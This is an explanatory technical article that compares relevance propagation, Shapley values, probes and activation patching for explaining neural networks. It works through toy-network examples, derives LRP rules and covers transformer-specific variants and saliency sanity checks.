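# Relevance propagation, Shapley values, probes and causal mediation: four ways to explain large neural networks compared

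## Four questions to ask about a network's output

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Large language models, the networks behind current chatbots, have billions of weights. Someone with full access to such a model can print every weight and intermediate result and still not know why it gave one answer rather than another, because hardly any of these numbers has an obvious meaning on its own. Interpretability research tries to explain how models arrive at their answers.

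Much of that research uses four families of methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides an output score backwards through the layers until every input has a share. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, average what an input adds to the output over many combinations of the other inputs. Probes are small models trained to predict a property of a text, such as whether a noun is plural, from the network's internal numbers. Causal mediation analysis, which practitioners mostly call activation patching, replaces internal numbers during a computation and measures how the output changes.

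Each of the four methods computes a different quantity, so two of them can give conflicting results for the same input even when neither is wrong. They are easy to mistake for rival measurements of a single quantity because all four produce a list of what "mattered".

### From tokens to a score

The standard architecture for large language models is the transformer, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) introduces as a device for predicting text from left to right. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the next steps in terms of the residual stream, a running sum of vectors at each token position. Each layer takes the current sum as input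 and adds the result of its computation back to the sum. The activation of any part of the network is the vector that part produces on a given input.

A layer contains an attention block and an MLP (or feedforward) block. The attention block consists of several attention heads. Each head assigns a weight to the current position and to every earlier one, forms a weighted mixture of their (linearly transformed) vectors, and adds the mixture to the stream at the current position, which is how information travels from one word to another. The MLP block handles one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. A common choice is $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. The numbers that come out of the nonlinear function are the neurons.

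After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities for the next token. Since the stream is a sum and the last step is linear, the logit of a token $w$ is itself a sum with one term for each component:

$$\text{logit}(w) = x \cdot u_w + \sum_{\text{heads } h} a_h \cdot u_w + \sum_{\text{MLP blocks } m} b_m \cdot u_w$$

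Here $x$ is the starting vector at the last position, $a_h$ and $b_m$ are what the heads and MLP blocks add there, and $u_w$ is the column of the final matrix that belongs to $w$. The sum has two limitations as an explanation of the model's output. Real transformers rescale the stream before they use it, so the sum is exact only if we treat the scaling factor as a constant. More seriously, a term such as $a_h \cdot u_w$ measures only the head's direct contribution and omits any effect the head has by changing the input of later layers.

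A single logit has no absolute scale, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Researchers therefore often explain a logit difference, the logit of one candidate token minus the logit of another. For the prompt "Rome is in", a natural choice is the logit of "Italy" minus the logit of "France".

Heads, MLP blocks and neurons are parts of the network's architecture. Researchers also train sparse autoencoders (SAEs), auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of learned directions called features. Only a few features are active on any one input. Many have a recognisable meaning, but Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, point out that training an SAE with a different random seed yields different features, and that there is no guarantee the network computes with them.

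### What each method measures

The four methods differ most sharply in whether and where they intervene. Intervening means setting a quantity to a chosen value, recomputing everything that depends on it, and comparing the new output with the old one. Madsen and colleagues distinguish input interventions, such as replacing a token with a mask symbol, from latent interventions, which change a value inside the network. A method can also describe a single run, or look for correlations across many runs, without intervening.

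| Question | Method | Kind of evidence | What it usually explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does the score divide over the parts? | Relevance propagation | Description of a run | One prediction |
| What does each input add on average? | Shapley values | Intervention on the inputs | One prediction, in some variants a dataset |
| What can be read from an activation? | Probes | Correlation | A dataset |
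| What changes if an activation is replaced? | Causal mediation | Intervention inside the network | A pair of inputs, often averaged over many pairs |

Suppose that, given the prompt "Rome is in", a model's logit for "Italy" is 4 higher than its logit for "France". Relevance propagation runs the model once, on the unaltered prompt. It then splits the 4 among the parts of the last layer, splits each part's share among that part's inputs, and continues back to the three tokens. Its rules aim to keep the total constant from layer to layer, so the shares of "Rome", "is" and "in" should add up to 4.

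Computing a Shapley value for "Rome" requires further runs with some of the tokens absent. The value is how much adding "Rome" to the tokens already present raises the logit difference, averaged over all possible orders of adding the three tokens.

A probe requires many prompts. A researcher might collect activations from thousands of them, some about European cities and some not, train a classifier to tell the two groups apart from the activations alone, and check its accuracy on prompts it has not seen. This does not change the network. Ferrando and colleagues point out that high accuracy establishes a correlation between activation and label, but gives no evidence that the model uses the information for its prediction.

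Causal mediation starts from two prompts. The one under study is usually called the clean input, and its altered version the corrupted input. In an illustration by Ferrando and colleagues, the researcher runs the model on "Paris is in", stores the output of one MLP block, and inserts it at the same place in the run on "Rome is in", which changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France". *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes moving from probes to such experiments as changing the question from whether information is present to whether a component contributes causally. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that testing every component this way takes a separate run for each, which requires a lot of computation in a large model.

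The popular warning that attribution is not causation is too coarse for this comparison, because it fits relevance propagation better than Shapley values. Shapley values are attributions, but they rest on interventions, since the model runs again with tokens missing. They leave out the inside of the network. Bau Lab's *Week 7* course notes include the warning, with sound advice for students to confirm any important-looking token by changing it.

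The local and global labels in the table's last column are not clear-cut. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) uses the standard definitions, in which a local explanation concerns one prediction and a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. It lists Shapley methods of both kinds. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Yu and colleagues, 2025) labels every feature-attribution method it surveys local, but among the studies that train classifiers as probes, it labels some local, some global and one both. The labels for probes vary because fitting and testing a probe takes a dataset, but anyone can then apply the probe to a single activation, which makes it look like an explanation of a single case. Even then, the evidence for the probe is its accuracy over the dataset.

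### A network small enough to check by hand

In a large model nobody knows the right answer in advance, which makes it hard to tell a bad explanation from a surprising one. A toy network avoids the problem. Take two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either 0 or 1. The first layer copies them:

$$A = x_1, \qquad B = x_2$$

The second layer has three units:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(A + B), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(A + B - 1), \qquad h_3 = B$$

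The output is $y = h_1 - h_2 + 0 \cdot h_3$. Four inputs are possible:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $A$ | $B$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

So $y$ is "$x_1$ or $x_2$". The unit $h_1$ counts how many inputs are on, and $h_2$ subtracts the surplus when both are. The unit $h_3$ holds an exact copy of $x_2$, but its weight in the output is 0, so changing $h_3$ cannot affect $y$.

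The simplest intervention one can try is to remove one input and keep everything else. The resulting change is the leave-one-out effect:

$$\text{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input with element $i$ absent. For a language model the recipe is to run the full prompt, then run it again once for each token with that token deleted or masked, and record each drop in the score. Covert and colleagues trace the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, the nineteenth-century rule for finding a cause by comparing two situations that differ in one circumstance only. In the toy network, let 0 stand for absence. At (1,0) the method does what one would hope: removing $x_1$ lowers the output from 1 to 0, removing $x_2$ changes nothing, and the effects are 1 and 0.

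At (1,1) it goes wrong, or seems to:

$$\text{LOO}_1 = y(1,1) - y(0,1) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

$$\text{LOO}_2 = y(1,1) - y(1,0) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

The output is 1, and both inputs get a score of 0. Yet removing both at once lowers the output to 0, so together they account for it. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a very similar network to illustrate this effect, which they call saturation: once one input has raised the output to its maximum, the other can't raise it further. Making a small change to an input instead of removing it also gives 0. The slope of $y$ with respect to either input is 0 at (1,1), because $h_1$ and $h_2$ rise at the same rate and cancel.

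The same situation often arises in language. If a film review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", a model may well rate it positive with either word deleted. Leave-one-out would then correctly give both words a score near 0, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that the words did not matter. The scores only measure whether each word was necessary given the other. This makes (1,1) a good test case for the four methods, because each has to account for an output of 1 when both inputs are 1.

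### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two standards for judging the answers that people easily confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces human readers, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but not faithful, for instance when a judge relies on a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

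They illustrate how much the two can differ with an invented system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users will trust the better-looking explanations, catch more of the model's mistakes, and score higher with the system than without it, although the highlighting has nothing to do with the model's reasons. They therefore reject both human ratings and users' success at a task as evidence of faithfulness. They also don't expect any method to be faithful on every input, because an explanation is an approximation and loses information, so they want faithfulness judged by degree rather than as a yes or no.

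"How the model arrived at its output" is still too vague to measure. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers a testable version, in which a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Madsen and colleagues set a stricter standard, calling an attribution faithful only relative to a stated family of interventions and a stated tolerance. The attribution must predict the effects of those interventions to within the tolerance, and training must have prepared the model for the altered states. Without that training, the test measures how the model behaves on inputs unlike those it was trained on.

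The toy network shows why the definition has to include the family of interventions. Suppose an explanation of (1,1) assigns a number $a$ to $x_1$ and a number $b$ to $x_2$, where each number predicts the drop in output when its input is removed, and their sum predicts the drop when both are removed. These predictions are correct for removing $x_1$ alone only if $a = 0$, for removing $x_2$ alone only if $b = 0$, and for removing both only if $a + b = 1$. No pair of numbers meets all three conditions. The pair (0, 0) is exact for single removals but off by 1 for the joint one, while (½, ½) is exact for the joint removal but off by ½ for each single one. Which pair is more faithful depends on which removals one cares about, regardless of how the numbers are computed.

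The difficulty also arises outside toy examples. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that any two of three accepted tests of faithfulness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Two of the tests apply to explanations that select a set of important inputs. Sufficiency measures how much of the score is lost when only the selected inputs remain, and a small loss is good. Comprehensiveness measures how much is lost when those inputs are removed, and a large loss is good. At (1,1), the explanation "$x_1$ is what matters" has a perfect sufficiency score, because $x_1$ alone keeps the output at 1, but it has the comprehensiveness score of an irrelevant input, because deleting $x_1$ changes nothing. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general idea of faithfulness leaves such choices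 open, and that whoever runs the test must justify them by how the explanation will be used.

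## Relevance propagation: dividing an output score layer by layer

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced LRP to explain image classifiers. They wanted to give each pixel a number, positive if the pixel counts towards a class and negative if it counts against it, with the numbers adding up to the classifier's score. LRP starts with that score as the output's relevance and passes it back layer by layer to the pixels. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, compare this process to current flowing through an electrical circuit, where none is lost at the junctions.

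Write $R_k$ for the relevance of unit $k$, and $R_{j \leftarrow k}$ for the share that goes from $k$ to unit $j$ in the layer below. LRP imposes two conditions:

$$\sum_j R_{j \leftarrow k} = R_k, \qquad R_j = \sum_k R_{j \leftarrow k}$$

A unit hands down exactly what it has, and its own relevance is the sum of the shares it gets. Together the conditions keep the total equal to the output score in every layer, a property called conservation:

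$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_k R_k = \sum_j R_j = \dots = \sum_i R_i$$

Bach and colleagues define LRP by constraints rather than by an algorithm, so algorithms that give different results can all qualify. Conservation does not guarantee a sensible answer. Suppose a linear model's score for a class is 3 because one input contributes 5 and another contributes −2. Dividing the 3 in proportion to the absolute sizes of the contributions gives about 2.1 and 0.9. These add up to 3, but the second input now appears to be evidence for the class when it counted against it.

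### Rules for dividing relevance

An algorithm needs a rule for the shares. Take an ordinary unit that computes

$$z_k = \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k, \qquad a_k = g(z_k)$$

where the $a_j$ are the activations below it, the $w_{jk}$ are weights, $b_k$ is a bias (a constant that the unit adds whatever the input), and $g$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. The simplest choice, the 0-rule, divides relevance in proportion to what each input contributes to $z_k$:

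$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k} R_k$$

If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 8, they receive relevances of 6 and 2. This division depends only on $R_k$ and the contributions to $z_k$, not on the function $g$. Relevance therefore passes through an elementwise nonlinearity unchanged, which later papers call the identity rule.

The bias $b_k$ is part of $z_k$, so it takes the fraction $b_k/z_k$ of the relevance, and no input receives that part. Treating the bias as an extra input that is always 1 restores conservation formally, but the real inputs still don't receive its share. One can also spread that share evenly over the real inputs, or leave the bias out of the denominator.

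The 0-rule has another weakness, which is that the shares can be enormous when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 3 and −2.99 and a relevance of 1, the shares are 300 and −299. The ε-rule adds a small stabilising constant to the denominator:

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(z_k)} R_k$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the shares shrink to about 27.3 and −27.2. They sum to only 0.09 because $\varepsilon$ absorbs the rest of the relevance.

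The αβ-rule instead handles positive and negative contributions separately. In the notation of Montavon and colleagues, where $+$ and $-$ mark the positive and negative parts of the weights and the activations are not negative:

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \left( \alpha \frac{a_j w_{jk}^+}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}^+} - \beta \frac{a_j w_{jk}^-}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}^-} \right) R_k, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1, \quad \beta \geq 0$$

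Bach and colleagues wrote a plus sign before $\beta$ and required $\alpha + \beta = 1$, which gives the same family of rules with the sign of $\beta$ reversed. The two parameters control how much counter-evidence appears in the explanation. Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ ignores all negative contributions, while $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ includes them and tends to concentrate the heatmap on fewer pixels. Montavon and colleagues report that $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ worked well on the image network CaffeNet, but $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

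The γ-rule is a softer version of the same idea. It keeps every contribution but enlarges the positive ones:

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j (w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_i a_i (w_{ik} + \gamma w_{ik}^+)} R_k$$

with the bias counted in the denominator as one more weight. At $\gamma = 0$ this is the 0-rule, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches the rule that ignores negative contributions. Its purpose is to reduce noise. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, use it for vision transformers, whose heatmaps are otherwise very noisy, but not for language models, where they saw no visible noise.

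Different layers of a network can use different rules. For instance, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses the ε-rule (with $\varepsilon = 1$) in the classification layer and the αβ-rule in the convolutional layers.

### Gradient times input

An older attribution method needs no rules at all. The gradient of the output with respect to an input, $\partial f / \partial x_i$, measures how steeply the output changes when that input changes slightly. Multiplying it by the input's value gives the attribution

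$$G_i = x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

In a network made of linear layers and ReLUs, the 0-rule gives each input a score equal to its value times the gradient of the output with respect to that input. An input therefore scores high if it is present and the output is sensitive to it.

To see why, suppose that at some layer every unit's relevance equals its activation times its gradient, $R_k = a_k \, \partial f / \partial a_k$. This is true at the output, where the relevance is $f$ and the gradient of $f$ with respect to itself is 1. A ReLU unit that is switched on has $a_k = z_k$, so $R_k / z_k$ is just its gradient. A unit that is switched off has an activation of 0 and passes nothing down. Putting this into the 0-rule gives

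$$R_j = a_j \sum_{k \text{ on}} w_{jk} \frac{R_k}{z_k} = a_j \sum_{k \text{ on}} w_{jk} \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k} = a_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}$$

where the last step is the chain rule of calculus. The relation therefore holds one layer further down, and by repetition it holds at the inputs. If the network has no biases, the attributions sum to $f(x)$. If it has biases, they sum to $f(x)$ minus whatever the biases absorb.

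The equivalence means that the 0-rule has the same weaknesses as gradients, which are noisy in deep networks. It also shows that a small $z_k$ causes no problem in such a network, because $R_k$ shrinks with it and the ratio stays equal to the gradient. The ε-rule guards against the explosions that arise when a different rule in a higher layer has assigned relevance to a unit whose activation is at or near 0. These explosions are a serious problem in transformers.

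### Deep Taylor decomposition

The rules so far are plausible, but they haven't been derived from anything more basic. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) introduced deep Taylor decomposition, the main attempt to do so. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by its value at a reference point plus, for each input, the slope there times the distance from that point. If the function is 0 at the reference point (a root), only the per-input terms are left, and they decompose the output. Finding a good root for an entire deep network is difficult, so the method expands the relevance of one neuron at a time, in terms of the layer immediately below.

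Montavon and colleagues give the derivation for ReLU networks. Assume that $R_k = a_k c_k$, where $c_k$ is positive and constant. The relevance is then itself a ReLU function of the activations below, with all weights and the bias multiplied by $c_k$. To find a root, scale down the inputs that have positive weights, all by the same proportion $t$, until the unit just reaches 0. Its value was $z_k$, and removing the proportion $t$ of the positive contributions lowers it by $t \sum_i a_i w_{ik}^+$, so

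$$t = \frac{z_k}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}^+}$$

The Taylor term of input $j$ is its slope, $c_k w_{jk}^+$, times the distance it moved, $t a_j$:

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = c_k w_{jk}^+ \cdot t a_j = \frac{a_j w_{jk}^+}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}^+} R_k$$

This is the αβ-rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. The derivation requires biases that are zero or negative, since a positive bias could keep the unit above 0 even with all its positive inputs removed. Montavon and colleagues therefore advise training networks under that restriction. The derivation also requires $c_k$ to be constant in every layer. For the lower layers, they argue only that it is approximately constant, because its dependence on any one activation is "diluted by two nested sums".

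The deep Taylor derivation justifies one rule, given one way of searching for a root. But Achtibat and colleagues derive the ε-rule from the same framework by expanding around a different point and assigning the remainder to a bias term. Using deep Taylor decomposition therefore means choosing a reference point instead of a rule, and that choice must also be justified.

One such argument is continuity: nearly identical inputs should have nearly identical explanations. Montavon and colleagues illustrate it with a small ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs,

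$$f = \tfrac12 \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$$

Gradient times input assigns 3 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$ at $(3, 2.9)$, but 0 to $x_1$ and 3 to $x_2$ at $(2.9, 3)$, although the output is the same and each input has changed by only 0.1. The deep Taylor rule assigns 1.55 and 1.45 at the first point, and 1.45 and 1.55 at the second. Someone who wants to know which input set the maximum may still prefer gradient times input.

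### Different rules on the same small network

We can check the consequences of the choice on the toy network from the previous section. At the input (1,1) it has $h_1 = 2$, $h_2 = 1$ and $h_3 = 1$, and its output is $y = h_1 - h_2 + 0 \cdot h_3 = 1$. The 0-rule divides the output in proportion to the contributions 2, −1 and 0, so the relevance is 2 at $h_1$, −1 at $h_2$ and 0 at $h_3$. Zero is correct for $h_3$ because it is a copy of $x_2$ that the output doesn't use.

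The unit $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(A + B)$ has two equal contributions and no bias, so $A$ and $B$ get 1 each. The unit $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(A + B - 1)$ has contributions of 1 and 1 and a bias of −1, which makes $z = 1$. Under the 0-rule each input gets

$$\frac{1}{1} \times (-1) = -1$$

and the bias gets $\frac{-1}{1} \times (-1) = +1$. Adding the shares from both units leaves 0 for $x_1$, 0 for $x_2$ and 1 for the bias. These agree with gradient times input, as they must, and also with the leave-one-out effects.

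Now leave the bias out of the denominator. The two contributions to $h_2$ sum to 2, so each input gets $\frac12 \times (-1) = -\frac12$ from that unit, and its total is $1 - \frac12 = \frac12$. The other rules give further answers:

| Rule at (1,1) | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Bias of $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-rule, bias in the denominator | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0-rule, bias left out | ½ | ½ | – |
| γ-rule with $\gamma = 1$, bias in the denominator | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 |
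| αβ-rule with $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | ½ | ½ | – |
| αβ-rule with $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | 1 | 1 | – |

Every row has the same network, input and output. Under the γ-rule, the inputs' scores rise continuously from 0 towards ½ as $\gamma$ increases, so one can set them anywhere in that range by choosing $\gamma$. Requiring conservation excludes only the last row, where the scores sum to 2. The αβ-rule conserves relevance only where a unit has contributions of both signs, and $h_1$ has no negative contributions to offset the doubled positive ones.

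The first and second rows conserve relevance equally well, but the first credits the whole output to a constant. This is an odd explanation, because the network outputs 0 when both inputs are off and only the constants remain. But the first row's input scores, 0 and 0, are the ones that correctly predict the effect of removing a single input. An LRP score is therefore incomplete without the rule that produced it, including how that rule treats biases.

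Users often pick the rule by its results. Montavon and colleagues recommend that anyone dissatisfied with the standard settings try a larger set of rules and keep the one that does best at "pixel-flipping", a test that removes the highest-scoring pixels first and measures how quickly the model's score falls. This is reasonable engineering, but the pixel-flipping score of a rule chosen this way isn't independent evidence for the rule.

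### Where transformers break conservation

In an ordinary layer, relevance travels through a weighted sum of activations. Transformers contain three operations that do not have this form, and *XAI for Transformers* (2022) found that they can "severely" impair the conservation that existing attribution methods rely on. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) had already derived a Taylor-based rule for the normalisation layers of image networks. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) had applied LRP to a transformer, but only to rank attention heads, so it stopped the propagation at the heads, before the input.

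Gradient times input doubles the relevance at each product of two variables on the way down through the network. An attention head multiplies its attention weights by value vectors (the transformed vectors that it mixes), and the MLP blocks of many recent models multiply two vectors element by element, with one gating the other. For a product $f = p \cdot v$, the gradient with respect to $p$ is $v$, so gradient times input gives $p$ the score $pv$. It gives $v$ the same score, so the total is $2pv$, twice the output.

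Normalisation has the opposite problem. It divides each entry of a vector by a measure of the vector's overall size, such as the root mean square:

$$f_j(x) = \frac{x_j}{g(x)}$$

Doubling $x$ also doubles $g(x)$ and leaves the result unchanged. An expansion around $x$ therefore gives almost no effect to distribute, and 99% or more of the relevance goes to the bias term at common settings.

The last of the three is softmax, which turns a head's raw attention scores into weights that sum to 1. When all $N$ scores are 0, every weight is still $1/N$, and dividing in proportion to the inputs cannot account for this positive output.

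### Repairs: CP-LRP and AttnLRP

*XAI for Transformers* restores conservation by treating the difficult parts as constants. Later papers call this method CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. It computes the normaliser $g(x)$ as usual, then treats it as a fixed number during the backward pass. Normalisation then becomes rescaling, so the identity rule applies and relevance passes through unchanged. Achtibat and colleagues later derived the same rule from a Taylor expansion around 0.

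CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants too. A head's output is then a sum of value vectors with fixed weights, and all the relevance goes to the values. The explanation therefore covers what information a head moved from a position, but not why the head attended there. If a head at "in" copies information from "Rome", CP-LRP can credit the copied information but not the query and key vectors whose match produced the attention weight.

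AttnLRP sends relevance through the attention weights as well. For a product of $N$ factors it gives each factor an equal share, which for two factors is the half rule:

$$R_p = R_v = \tfrac12 R_{pv}$$

Achtibat and colleagues show that this is also the Shapley value of each factor when 0 stands for absence. Combining it with the ε-rule gives a rule for the matrix product $O = AV$ of attention weights and values. The relevance of the weight $A_{ji}$ is

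$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p A_{ji} V_{ip} \frac{R(O_{jp})}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}$$

and the relevance of $V_{ip}$ is the same expression summed over $j$. The 2 in the denominator prevents the double counting, and up to the tiny leak into $\varepsilon$ the rule conserves relevance.

For softmax, AttnLRP expands the function around its actual input and lets a bias term absorb the remainder. The slope of the weight $s_j$ with respect to the score $x_i$ is $s_j(1 - s_i)$ if $i = j$ and $-s_j s_i$ otherwise. Multiplying by $x_i R(s_j)/s_j$ and summing over $j$ gives

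$$R(x_i) = x_i \Big( R(s_i) - s_i \sum_j R(s_j) \Big)$$

Suppose the raw scores are 2 and 0, so the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has a relevance of 0, the rule gives the first score a relevance of $2 \times (1 - 0.88) = 0.24$ and the second score 0. The other 0.76 goes to the bias term.

That is a large loss for a method based on conservation, but earlier attempts to avoid it failed badly. Some variants spread the bias share evenly over the scores, and others applied the identity rule. Both can assign relevance to a score of 0, and the next step down then divides by that 0. On a question about a 1922 Everest expedition, Achtibat and colleagues found relevances between −4 and 4 with AttnLRP and CP-LRP, but magnitudes around $10^{15}$ with the two variants that enforce conservation.

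The softmax rule is still partly arbitrary. Adding 1 to both scores in the example changes none of the weights, so it has no effect on the network's output. But the rule now assigns the two scores relevances of 0.36 and −0.12 instead of 0.24 and 0, which divides the same total differently.

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, prove that both methods amount to gradient times input with an altered gradient. Software libraries for neural networks have a "detach" command, which keeps a number in the forward computation but treats it as constant when computing gradients. Detaching the attention weights and the normaliser gives CP-LRP. To get the half rule, one rewrites a product as

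$$\tfrac12 pv + \big[\tfrac12 pv\big]_{\text{detached}}$$

The value is unchanged and the gradient is half as large. This made AttnLRP 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software in reported measurements. The input relevances add up exactly to the logit only if every bias in the model is set to zero, so zeroing the biases and checking the sum is a useful test of whether an implementation is correct.

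### What the 2024 results support

Achtibat and colleagues claimed that AttnLRP was the most faithful method available for transformers and needed about as much computation as one backward pass. They measured faithfulness by replacing tokens with a baseline value, once from most to least relevant and once in the reverse order, and taking the area between the two curves of the model's output, where a larger area is better. On Wikipedia text with the LLaMa 2-7b model, AttnLRP scored 10.93 and CP-LRP 7.85. On film reviews, the scores were 2.50 and 1.72. They left KernelSHAP, an approximation of Shapley values, out of the language-model comparison because it took too much computation.

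AttnLRP's advantage over CP-LRP varied a lot with the architecture. A question-answering test measured how often the token rated most relevant lay inside the correct answer. On Mixtral 8x7b, which has gated MLP blocks and an additional softmax that routes tokens between subnetworks, AttnLRP scored 96% and CP-LRP 50%. On Flan-T5-XL, they scored 94% and 91%. This fits the explanation that AttnLRP gains most where a model has many products and softmaxes. Architecture can't fully explain the difference, though, because Arras and colleagues found that CP-LRP did better than AttnLRP on GPT-2.

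In their tests on a vision transformer, the choice of rule for the plain linear layers made far more difference than AttnLRP's main innovation, its new treatment of attention. CP-LRP scored 2.53 with the ε-rule and 6.06 with the γ-rule, and switching from the latter to AttnLRP raised the score only to 6.19.

Relevance propagation also gives every hidden neuron a score without extra computation. Achtibat and colleagues gave the small language model Phi-1.5 the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", which it continues with "Arctic", and used these scores to find a neuron in layer 17 that responds to text about cold. They then switched that neuron off and strongly amplified another connected with sweets, and the model generated text in which ice bears live in a candy store. The demonstration shows that the scores can help researchers find neurons that influence the output. It doesn't test the size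 of the first neuron's relevance, because two neurons changed at once and the amplified one may have caused most of the change in the output.

### Position, and an implementation for any architecture

The variants since then mostly address what AttnLRP leaves out. A transformer needs information about word order, and some models supply it by adding a position vector $P_i$ to each token's embedding $E_i$. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, observe that earlier methods assign relevance to the token's part of this sum only, so the position's part disappears and conservation fails at the very first layer. They treat each input as a pair of token and position, and divide the relevance of the sum $z_i$ by the ε-rule:

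$$R(P_i) = P_i \, \frac{R(z_i)}{P_i + E_i + \varepsilon}$$

Many current models instead use rotary encoding, which rotates the query and key vectors in every layer by an angle that depends on position. For these models, the method assigns the rotations half the relevance of the rotated queries plus half that of the rotated keys, and collects this relevance separately for each layer. Bakish and colleagues report large improvements over AttnLRP on language and vision models, and in some cases the positional relevance alone beat the standard methods. Their rules for rotary encoding conserve relevance, but their final score for a token adds up only the positive parts of its relevance, so the scores in the heatmap no longer add up to the output.

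Earlier LRP software needed custom code for each kind of layer, so new architectures kept requiring more code. DynamicLRP, from *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025), instead works through the graph of elementary operations that a neural-network library already records to compute gradients. If an operation's rule needs an activation that the graph has not stored, the algorithm leaves a placeholder, called a promise, with instructions for recovering the value from further back in the graph and then finishing the division of relevance. This makes LRP easier to apply to an unfamiliar model, but someone still has to choose the rule for each operation.

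*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses LRP to describe a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. It computes AttnLRP relevances, as input times modified gradient, for a transformer that forecasts time series, then averages their absolute values over many samples to score how strongly each input variable affects the forecast. Taking absolute values stops positive and negative relevance from cancelling across samples, but it also breaks conservation, so the averages rank the variables without dividing up any particular output.

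## Do relevance scores track what the network does?

Conservation makes relevance scores add up, but it doesn't ensure that they depend on how the network reached its output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced two tests of this dependence for image heatmaps. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either layer by layer from the output downwards or in a single layer, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a properly trained network. If a method's heatmaps stay the same when the weights change, the method can't help find faults in the weights.

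Plain gradients passed the random-weights test. Guided backpropagation, which computes gradients but sets negative values to 0 at every ReLU, failed. Its heatmaps stayed almost the same with random weights and looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. Gradient times input gave a mixed result. With signs included, the rank correlation between old and new heatmaps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Without signs, the heatmaps stayed similar, and the bird in the picture was still visible. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) found that multiplying by the input carries the input's structure into the heatmap whatever the weights are. It also found that conclusions from images do not transfer directly to text.

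Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, ran such tests on several LRP rules. The αβ-rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, which deep Taylor decomposition justifies, did badly. For one picture, its heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical. Across 200 images, the structural similarity between heatmaps for the correct class and for a random class was close to 1, the value for identical images, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for gradient-based methods. A heatmap that is the same for every class cannot explain why the network chose "cat", though it may show where there is something in the picture.

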